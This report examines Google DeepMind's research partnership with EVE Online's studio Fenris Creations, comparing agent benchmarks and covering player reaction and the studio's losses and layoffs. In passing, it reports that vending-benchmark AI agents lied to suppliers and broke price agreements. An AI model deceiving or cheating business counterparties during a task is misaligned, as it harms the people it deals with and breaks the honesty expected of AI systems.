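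| Make Me a Million-Bench | 77 hours | Three models, 15 businesses | Real companies | Highest profit | Browser, email and payment services |
| EVE Online, as people play it | Months or years | Thousands of people | Other players and computer-controlled pirates | Players choose | Screen, keyboard and mouse |

A simulated year of selling drinks takes roughly as many steps as a day of Minecraft, or fewer. Andon Labs puts a full run of the simulated year at 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. The Minecraft agents called their model roughly 24,000 times, or 6,000 times each. The comparison is rough because messages and model calls aren't quite the same thing. An agent playing EVE Online at the Minecraft pace for 30 days without a break would need almost 160,000 calls.

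Of EVE Online's four demands, long-horizon planning is the one with the strongest evidence that AI agents can cope. The Minecraft agents completed a chain of 13 steps in which each depended on earlier ones, and the vending agents had to order stock before they could sell it. But both usually learned about their mistakes quickly, and neither had to trace a defeat to a decision made months earlier. A Minecraft agent that walked into lava died at once, and a vending agent with too few drinks would see sales fall within days.

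Tests of memory are also encouraging but incomplete. The Minecraft agents kept their plan intact even though their software repeatedly compressed their context. In Vending-Bench 2, a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens during a run, far more than a context window holds, and Andon Labs reports that the best models show no decline over the year. However, much of that text is probably reasoning the agent can safely forget.

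There is less evidence on continual learning. The Minecraft agents improved by writing notes and reusable code, while their model stayed the same. SIMA 2's model did change as it practised ASKA. The team measured its progress in that game, but not whether it still played Valheim as well as before. This is worth checking because its mathematics and science scores were lower after its original training. None of these worlds changed its rules midway, whereas EVE Online's rules change when the studio weakens a popular ship.

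The social demands are the least tested. Four agents cooperated in Minecraft and three competed in the Arena, but no agent had to do both at the level of an alliance, where members share an enemy but still compete for money and rank. In a group of three or four, each agent can keep track of all the others. With 1,000 agents, there would be 499,500 possible pairs, and each agent would have to decide whose promises to remember.

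## What did the leaders say, and how did players respond?

In May 2026, before they had any results to show, the leaders of both companies promised research first and new kinds of play later. Much of what they said is too general to check. Most players seem to have accepted the plan without much protest.

### Pétursson's case

Pétursson's main argument is that EVE Online lets researchers explore intelligence inside "something that already behaves like a living world". He made this argument in a 6 May post to players, under the byline Hilmar. In the same post, he admitted that he never missed a chance to brag to people at Google DeepMind about what his players had built.

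Long before the partnership, Pétursson and Hassabis discussed an AI that would play EVE Online. Pétursson told PocketGamer.biz that they had talked about an "AlphaEve" at the start of 2017, though it was then "far away from being a doable thing". That was about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and two years before AlphaStar's success in StarCraft II. According to Tom's Hardware, he has also joked that EVE would be "the final boss for AI in games", meaning the last and hardest opponent.

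In a statement that Moufarek and Bolton included in their August article, he also said the research would help people understand how humans and AI can coexist in a virtual world "before we have to contend with the same questions in real life". He told PocketGamer.biz that it is better to constrain agents inside "arguably human environments" than to let them "run loose in reality".

That order makes sense in principle, since a player swindled by an agent in New Eden loses a spaceship rather than their real savings. But agents already operate in the real world. Andon Labs has let three AI models run real online businesses, and Google sells agent services to companies. The stage of the research that would bring people and agents together has no date, so anything EVE may teach people about living with AI will probably come after they are already doing so.

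Pétursson also pointed PocketGamer.biz to roughly 5,200 papers on Google Scholar that refer to EVE, as a sign of the value of two decades of documented behaviour. The number shows that academics find the game interesting, but it is weaker evidence that EVE is useful for AI research. A paper can mention EVE in a single sentence, and a good place to study people may not be a good test for AI agents.

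He made his most sweeping prediction to Garratt, saying the partners would find something to "make life for all of us better in the long run". He reasoned that playing and learning are closely related, and that players constantly tell him EVE has taught them the truth about themselves. He described the DeepMind staff as "giddy" about working with the game, though their own public statements are calmer.

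### Google DeepMind's case

Hassabis talked mostly about games in general in his press-release statement, which GamingOnLinux printed in full. He recalled starting his career "designing and programming complex AI simulation games" such as Theme Park, in which simulated visitors wander the player's amusement park. He said games had been central to DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaStar and SIMA, and called them "the perfect training ground for developing and testing AI algorithms". His only comments on EVE Online itself were that it was amazingly complex and driven by its players. He also said he had known Pétursson for many years and had long admired his work.

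Moufarek was more specific about the game. In a statement within Pétursson's post, he called EVE "a one-of-a-kind simulation for testing general-purpose artificial intelligence", meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task. "One-of-a-kind" is fair for EVE's size and age, but another DeepMind partner, Strange Loop Games, makes Eco, which also has a player-run economy and government, on far smaller servers.

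Moufarek also described the game as a "safe sandbox environment", and Hassabis spoke of advancing AI research "safely". Using an offline copy keeps the research away from live players, but it doesn't ensure that an agent will behave well outside the game, particularly if it has learned to succeed under rules that permit scams.

Bolton's views are harder to establish. Pétursson promised in his post that Bolton would say more at Fanfest, but a transcript or detailed account of his remarks there is hard to find. The best guide is the August article, which Bolton wrote with Moufarek, so its arguments belong to both of them.

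They start from the premise that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books", so an AI that can only master games with clear objectives will not be enough. They also argue that AI has improved the games it played. They cite AlphaGo's Move 37, which commentators at first took for a mistake and which led expert Go players to try new strategies. They say the aim is for AI to be "a catalyst, not a replacement".

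Move 37 may be a poor guide to EVE Online, though. Go players all use the same board and rules, so anyone can study the move and try it. A fleet tactic that worked against other AI agents in an offline copy might fail against people, and the studio could change the ships involved a month later. An alliance that found a good use for the tactic would also have a strong reason to keep it secret.

Moufarek and Bolton suggest that new gameplay could include computer-controlled characters that adapt to players in ways scripted ones cannot. Their team holds workshops with studios to build playable prototypes, which it judges by whether they are fun. It has held at least one with Fenris. Moufarek and Bolton did not describe any of the prototypes.

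### On stage at Fanfest

EVE Fanfest 2026 ran from 14 to 16 May at the Harpa concert hall in Reykjavík. The game's new expansion, Cradle of War, had top billing in the main keynote. Fenris Creations' *EVE Fanfest Wrapped* (2026) lists the discussion of the DeepMind partnership among the other highlights, along with an epic poem about New Eden.

The Nosy Gamer, a blogger who watched the keynote live, wrote that Pétursson seemed to imply that chess and Go became more approachable and more popular after computers beat Garry Kasparov and Lee Sedol. The blogger thought that if Pétursson expected DeepMind's research to do the same for EVE Online, he had taken "a wrong turn down the rabbit hole".

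The blogger's doubt seems justified. Those matches gave the public a famous champion, a single opponent and a result within days. An offline test of memory and planning could last for months without a human opponent or a clear winner. DeepMind could stage something more watchable, such as a fleet battle between its agents and a well-known alliance, but it hasn't announced any such event.

Icelandic President Halla Tómasdóttir spoke at Fanfest, in what her office called a special event, about how AI could support wellbeing and creativity. Pétursson and Bolton discussed the pitfalls and opportunities of AI in the same session. It is unclear whether the session was part of the keynote or a separate event. Her office's account, dated 15 May, quotes neither man and gives no examples of the pitfalls.

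The president argued that virtual worlds "reflect the real world" and are therefore an ideal place to explore how to develop AI for good. She also said companies and communities urgently need to guide the technology responsibly. She supported the idea behind the partnership but did not judge its terms in the published extracts of her speech.

Fenris has since added some substance to its talk about society by hiring a former Icelandic minister, Áslaug Arna Sigurbjörnsdóttir, as senior director for AI partnerships. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Former Icelandic minister joins Fenris Creations to lead AI partnerships*, she will lead research in EVE Frontier on how autonomous agents make decisions and adapt over long periods. The studio plans to involve AI laboratories, universities and policymakers in the research, which builds partly on the DeepMind partnership. Outside researchers could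 make the work more credible, especially if they are free to publish results that embarrass the studio.

### Which statements can anyone check?

The table sorts the main statements by subject and gives the evidence that would confirm or refute each one.

| Statement | Subject | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The collaboration will produce published papers (Pétursson) | Research | A paper about agents in EVE Online |
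| EVE is a good test for general-purpose AI (Moufarek) | Research | Agents that improve in EVE also improve at unrelated tasks |
| Aura Guidance has already delivered "real player value" (Moufarek and Bolton) | Gameplay | Results from the studio's randomised trial |
| Agents will go to EVE Frontier before EVE Online or EVE Vanguard (Moufarek and Bolton) | Gameplay | The order in which agents appear in the games |
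| The partners will explore new gaming experiences (Hassabis) | Gameplay | Almost any prototype would count |
| EVE will show how people and AI can coexist (Pétursson) | Society | A study with both, though nobody has defined success |
| The research will make everyone's life better (Pétursson) | Society | None, without a date or a measure |

The statements about papers, Aura Guidance and the order of the games are the most useful because an outsider could check them without having to interpret vague words. The Aura Guidance statement could be settled soonest, since Fenris should already have the data.

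None of these statements has a deadline, so Pétursson could still say he expects a paper if none has appeared by 2028. The next Fanfest, on 13–15 May 2027, would be a natural occasion for the partners to show results or at least announce dates.

### A muted response

On 29 May, two weeks after the joint appearance, Rock Paper Shotgun described the plans for EVE as "broadly vague" and reported that the partnership had escaped "any significant backlash" from players. The site found this surprising because EVE's players are known to be outspoken and many PC gamers are hostile to generative AI.

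9to5Google, a technology news site, also found it hard to tell what the two companies wanted from the partnership, and thought the wording of the announcement suggested that Fenris was anxiously expecting a backlash. Pétursson's post gives this some support, since he wrote repeatedly of "intelligence" but used the term "AI" only once, when describing Bolton's earlier research.

EVE's players have protested before. When the studio began promoting EVE Frontier, PC Gamer's *EVE players are in revolt over CCP's blockchain plans* quoted one player's complaint in its headline, "None of us want this crypto slop". The developers' pitch had left its reporter open to the idea, but the reporter found that most existing EVE players were not. Given that history, the players' quiet in May 2026 is probably significant.

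One likely reason is that the research has not affected the game people play. Much of the anger about AI in games concerns generated art and writing, and an agent that mines asteroids on an offline server produces neither. But Rock Paper Shotgun also listed shortages of computer parts among gamers' grievances, and keeping the agents offline does not ease those shortages.

EVE's players are also used to science in their game. The Nosy Gamer noted that over ten years they have submitted a billion scientific classifications by sorting research data inside EVE Online. But they chose to do that and knew what it was for, so they might be less relaxed about AI agents joining their corporations uninvited.

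The vagueness of the plans may have limited players' objections. It is easier to object to a blockchain game that is about to go on sale than to unspecified "new gaming experiences" with no release date. If so, players may object more once the partners announce a feature.

### Arguments for and against

Of the ten reader comments under GamingOnLinux's report, four broadly approved of the AI research and three disliked it. One reader was puzzled about what Google wanted, and two comments did not discuss AI.

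Players who approved gave different reasons. One thought that studying AI in a game sandbox made "a surprising amount of sense", and another hoped it might help the studio sort out an extremely complicated game. A third argued that AI researchers have more to learn from game developers than the other way round, and that the deal would at least let them do so.

A reader, Mambo, liked that Google would not be experimenting on live people, but doubted the experiment would be easy to make useful. A recorded war, like replayed market prices, would not react to an agent, so DeepMind would have to simulate the agent's opponents and then their allies, making the recording less and less useful. Mambo also pointed out that many of EVE's famous stories depend on relationships outside the game. An alliance leader may trust a spy because the two have been friends for years, and a copy of the server would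 not include that friendship.

The critics' comments were shorter. One wrote "boo AI", another welcomed the studio's independence "but AI come on", and a third joked that somebody must have told Fenris that every announcement needs AI in it. The last complaint has some merit, since the announcement explained so little.

A Tom's Hardware reader raised a more serious worry, arguing that people behave worse in games than in real life, so an AI that learned from EVE's players might become malicious. This is the opposite of the president's view that virtual worlds reflect the real one, and both are partly right. A player may organise a brilliant supply line and rob a friend in the same week, and an agent that imitated the player could learn to do both. However, the vending-machine agents lied to suppliers and broke price agreements without having learned from EVE, so keeping agents away from the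 game would not ensure that they behave honestly.

EVE bloggers have also criticized the studio's management. wilhelm2451 had worried since the buyback that Pétursson and his colleagues would return to an old pattern of getting carried away by a new idea and laying people off when it fails. A player who shares that worry could see the AI research as another distraction from EVE Online, even if they don't object to AI itself.

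### How representative is this evidence?

Very little of this evidence represents EVE Online's roughly 250,000 players. GamingOnLinux's commenters are Linux users who may never have played the game. Four of the ten approved, but even in a random sample of EVE players, that result would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. People who travel to Reykjavík for Fanfest are probably fonder of the studio than most players, and The Nosy Gamer and wilhelm2451 speak only for themselves.

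Rock Paper Shotgun's judgment is better evidence, because a reporter would have had trouble missing a revolt like the one over blockchain. It shows that few players were angry enough to complain loudly, though the rest may have supported the deal, mildly disliked it or not cared. It is unclear what the leaders of the large alliances think, or the members of the Council of Stellar Management, which players elect to advise the studio. Their opinions would carry more weight than those in a comment section, because council members answer to voters and an alliance leader can take thousands of players to war.

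A survey of active players would be the simplest way to find out what they think. Subscription numbers would be a poor substitute because the Cradle of War expansion came out on 9 June, less than five weeks after the announcement, and a popular expansion could easily attract enough subscribers to offset a few thousand cancellations over AI.

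## Can the independent studio pay its way?

Fenris Creations could not have kept spending at its 2025 rate for long without outside money. EVE Online brought in far more than it cost to run, but the company spent more than that surplus while building two new games. Since May 2026 it has had no parent company to help cover its losses, and in November it began cutting jobs.

### Profitable or not?

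Fenris Creations said in its May announcement that it was profitable, with "strong reserves" and more than $70 million of revenue in 2025. It also reported a record month in November and the second-best quarter in EVE Online's history. But Pearl Abyss had just cited persistent operating losses as a reason for selling. wilhelm2451 thought the two accounts differed so much that it seemed reasonable to conclude somebody was lying.

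The Nosy Gamer's *Pearl Abyss Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) supports the sales figures, putting revenue for the last quarter of 2025 at $18.8 million, the studio's best under Pearl Abyss. But the 2025 filing of CCP ehf., the Icelandic company now called Fenris Creations ehf., contradicts the claim of profit. The filing, quoted in The Nosy Gamer's *The Final Board Of Directors' View Of CCP Games* (2026), reported revenue of $70.3 million and a net loss of $14.0 million after all costs, interest and tax, up from $2.9 million in 2024.

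The widely reported loss of $19 million in 2024 comes from the accounts of Pearl Abyss Iceland, the holding company that owned the studio. These accounts combine the results of the holding company, the studio and its subsidiaries and leave out sales between them, which is probably why they show less revenue than the studio's own accounts. They show a loss of $28.8 million for 2025.

| Accounts for 2025 | What they cover | Revenue | Net loss |
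|---|---|---|---|
| CCP ehf. | The Icelandic studio, with its subsidiaries' results in one line | $70.3 million | $14.0 million |
| Pearl Abyss Iceland group | The holding company, the studio and all subsidiaries | $65.3 million | $28.8 million |
| Pearl Abyss, "discontinued operations" | The business it sold, as it appears in the parent's books | Not shown | ₩33.6 billion (about $23 million) |

The last figure comes from The Nosy Gamer's *Pearl Abyss Q1 2026 Earnings Letter* (2026). The smallest loss may be the best guide to what the buyers took on, because the holding company stayed with Pearl Abyss. But none of the three figures shows a profit, although Fenris wrote that "the company" was profitable. It may have meant that EVE Online is profitable, or that the company would be if it weren't developing new games.

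The losses were also growing when the studio was sold. Pearl Abyss (2026) reported in its second-quarter letter that the sold business lost ₩7.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025, ₩8.3 billion in the third, ₩11.0 billion in the fourth and ₩12.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The fourth quarter of 2025 brought the studio's best sales in years but also its largest loss of that year. From January 2026 until the sale, the studio had operating costs of ₩48.4 billion on revenue of ₩31.6 billion, according to Inven Global, or ₩1.53 in costs for every ₩1 of revenue.

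### How EVE Online can make money while the company loses it

An online game that already exists is cheap to keep running. marketsforISK's *Review of the 2025 Pearl Abyss Iceland Report & Accounts* (2026), by a player who analyses the filings every year, breaks down the group's results:

| Pearl Abyss Iceland group, 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 65.3 |
| Direct cost of running the games | −6.6 |
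| Development, marketing, administration and other operating costs | −92.1 |
| Government grants | +4.4 |
| Operating loss | −29.0 |

About 90% of revenue was left after direct costs, but this was not EVE Online's profit, because the other $92.1 million of costs included developers and marketing for EVE Online as well as for the new games. If at least $29 million of that went on the new games, the rest of the business broke even or better.

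That seems likely. Operating costs averaged about $239,000 for each of the group's 385 employees, so $29 million would pay for about 121 of them. The British subsidiary, which makes EVE Vanguard, averaged 87 people, and EVE Frontier has its own team. Management also blamed the loss on the two new games and on making the Carbon engine open source. Marketing costs rose 34% while the studio promoted early versions of both games.

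The studio counts all development spending as a cost in the year it happens, which makes its losses look worse while a game is in development. It could instead have recorded some of that spending as an asset and charged it against profit after the games came out. That would have reduced the 2025 loss but not the amount of cash spent.

Losses on this scale are not new. According to marketsforISK, the group made $13.6 million in 2019 and has lost money every year since, including about $19 million a year from 2022 to 2024. Losses since Pearl Abyss bought the studio total $82 million, excluding a $50 million write-down. EVE Online's sales of subscriptions and in-game items rose 11% to $60.8 million in 2025, still below their 2013 peak of $72 million.

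### What paid for the losses, and what became of the loan?

The group ended 2025 with $1.2 million more cash than it started with, despite losing $28.8 million. The largest contribution was $12 million from an advance linked to EVE Frontier. Another $5 million came from selling intangible assets and $3 million from an "exclusivity right" that marketsforISK could not explain. The group also kept $2 million in cash by adding interest on its Pearl Abyss loan to the debt instead of paying it. Few of these sources will be available every year.

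marketsforISK's *Review of the 2024 Pearl Abyss Iceland Report & Accounts* (2025) put the group's cash at $13 million at the end of 2024, so it had about $14 million a year later. That would cover about six months of losses at the 2025 rate, which makes "strong reserves" hard to accept unless the buyout brought in a good deal of new money. It also complicates Pétursson's claim that separate financing keeps EVE Frontier from drawing on EVE Online's revenue. The group had received $37.5 million for token rights in 2022 and 2023, and most of that must have been gone.

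The $50 million loan originally came from a bank. Pearl Abyss, then the studio's parent, became the lender in 2023 and charged 4.6% interest. Repayment was due in October 2026, which is one reason marketsforISK wrote in May that the studio needed new money or a very rapid return to profit.

Fenris probably no longer owes that loan, and may never have been the borrower. One of marketsforISK's readers noticed that the loan was missing from CCP ehf.'s filing, which suggests the holding company had borrowed the money. Pearl Abyss sold the studio but kept the holding company, which is now in liquidation. If so, the debt stayed inside Pearl Abyss, which could collect it from the proceeds of the sale or write it off.

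Pearl Abyss's balance sheet for 30 June is some evidence that Fenris no longer owed it $50 million. Loans to a subsidiary cancel out in the group's accounts, but Pearl Abyss had sold Fenris, so it should have listed any outstanding loan as an asset, worth about ₩77 billion. Its short-term receivables came to only ₩72.2 billion, which presumably includes payments due for Crimson Desert. The loan could be in a larger category, such as short-term financial instruments, but those are normally bank deposits. The balance sheet doesn't show who paid the debt, because it would look the same if the buyers had repaid the loan when the sale closed. Neither company appears to have explained what happened to the loan.

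The studio's own filing does include the $15 million advance. Fenris must start making quarterly repayments once EVE Frontier has its commercial release, so the launch will bring repayments as well as new revenue.

### From "no layoffs" to two rounds of cuts

In May, Fenris told employees and the local community that the change of ownership "does not involve restructuring or layoffs". It was still recruiting in June, when Iceland's public employment service, Vinnumálastofnun, advertised a job helping to publish EVE Frontier (*Publishing Producer*, 2026).

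The first cuts became public on 4 November, when Kerr reported that several employees had announced on LinkedIn that they were losing their jobs. One indicated that the layoffs had come as a surprise and blamed changes to the project. Fenris cut nine full-time positions, all on the EVE Frontier team. According to The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026), Fenris replied the next day that Frontier's leaders had proposed the cuts after reviewing the game's organisation and priorities, and that the cuts were not part of a company-wide restructuring. Fenris said the May statement had reflected its plans at the time.

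On 30 November, Fenris announced wider cuts. It gave no numbers in its public statement, but Eyrún Jónsdóttir, its managing director of games publishing, told the Icelandic press that the company would cut 25 jobs in Reykjavík, across its departments and games. Fenris wrote that the London cuts were a proposal, subject to consultation with staff, although a translation of Jónsdóttir's RÚV remarks quoted by The Nosy Gamer makes them sound final. Cutscene reported that the Shanghai studio was not affected.

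Most of the layoffs are on the EVE Frontier and EVE Vanguard teams. Community manager Peter Farrell said the EVE Online team was "minimally affected" (Kaser, 2026, *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season*). Departments that support all three games also lost staff.

Fenris can defend its May statement on the narrow ground that it covered the transition, not every later decision. But Fenris also said in the same announcement that it was profitable, so readers had little reason to expect layoffs within six months. Its managers had the accounts and knew how much the studio was losing.

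### How large are the cuts?

The 25 jobs cut in Reykjavík equal about 15% of the 165 people the Icelandic company employed at the end of 2025. This is a rough measure because the headcount was 11 months old by the time of the cuts. Including the nine Frontier jobs brings the two rounds to 34 jobs, or 21% of that headcount if all nine were in Iceland. Those 34 jobs are about 9% of the whole group's average of 385 employees in 2025, not counting any cuts in London.

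The savings from the job cuts look small next to the losses. Pay, pensions and employment taxes made up 57% of the group's operating costs, or about $136,000 per employee. At that average, cutting 34 jobs would save about $4.6 million a year, which is a third of the smallest loss reported for 2025 and less than a sixth of the group's loss. Severance pay will delay the savings. On these figures, the announced job cuts alone won't make the company profitable, though Fenris could save more by cutting marketing or outside contractors.

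### The company's reasons and the critics' reading

Fenris said the games industry was "moving faster than ever" and that business conditions had shifted, but it didn't say which ones. It wanted to put itself "on a sustainable footing" and give all three games a chance to fulfil their potential.

Exchange rates may explain some of the studio's losses. marketsforISK estimates that about 72% of revenue is tied to the dollar, while perhaps 90% of costs are in krónur, pounds and euros. On those assumptions, a 5% fall in the dollar would add about $4 million to costs and less than $1 million to revenue. But the studio was already losing money at the beginning of the year, so recent changes can explain only part of the losses.

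wilhelm2451 blames the management. He sees the cuts as the boom-and-bust cycle he had feared since the buyback, now without Pearl Abyss to cover the losses. He also complained that Fenris had posted the news only on X, though it publishes ordinary game updates as press releases on its own site.

The studio's history gives his argument some support. In 2011 it cut 20% of its staff worldwide and shifted resources away from an online game based on World of Darkness, after EVE players protested. In 2017 it stopped developing virtual-reality games and closed two offices. PC Gamer's *CCP Games shuts down VR development, lays off nearly 100 employees* quoted Pétursson calling those games a success while announcing the closures.

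Doing nothing new would also be risky for a company that depends on one game from 2003. wilhelm2451 accepts there is an argument for expanding, but thinks most companies only have one good idea. He doesn't predict bankruptcy, because EVE Online "still makes plenty of money" and the studio could shrink and live on that. The accounts broadly support this, provided Fenris is willing to drop the new games before the cash runs out.

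### Plans for 2027

Fenris says that its 2027 plans for all three games remain on track:

- **EVE Online** will get Conquests in February, a seasonal form of its wars between computer-run empires, with shared objectives and a clear winner in each war zone. An expansion will follow in the summer.
- **EVE Frontier** will move to an open beta and then a full launch.
- **EVE Vanguard** will let players support an empire's Conquest in the second quarter and enter early access on Steam, the PC games store, in the third. A paid alpha test opened on 10 November, less than three weeks before Fenris proposed cuts at the studio that makes the game.

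These dates may slip. In the accounts for 2024, management expected its new projects to enter "key release phases from mid-2025 onwards". A year later it used almost the same sentence, with the date changed to mid-2026. The team now has to meet the 2027 dates with fewer people.

### What the cuts could mean for the research

The first stage of DeepMind's research should be fairly safe, because it needs a working offline copy of EVE Online and the EVE team lost few people. The greater risk is in the shared departments. If the engineers who maintain the copy work there, DeepMind might wait longer for fixes or new features.

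The second stage is more at risk because it would bring people and agents together in EVE Frontier. Early players can already enter that game around the clock, so DeepMind could run a small study before the full launch. But it would need many more players to study markets or alliances, and a smaller team may take longer to build a game that attracts them. Fenris's statement on 30 November repeated the plan to launch Frontier but did not mention DeepMind or the research.

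If Frontier launches and few people play it, Fenris will owe repayments on the advance with little new income to cover them, and will be more tempted to close Frontier. EVE Online would then be the obvious place to study people and agents together, but Moufarek and Bolton have said that agents will not enter it until their capabilities are mature.
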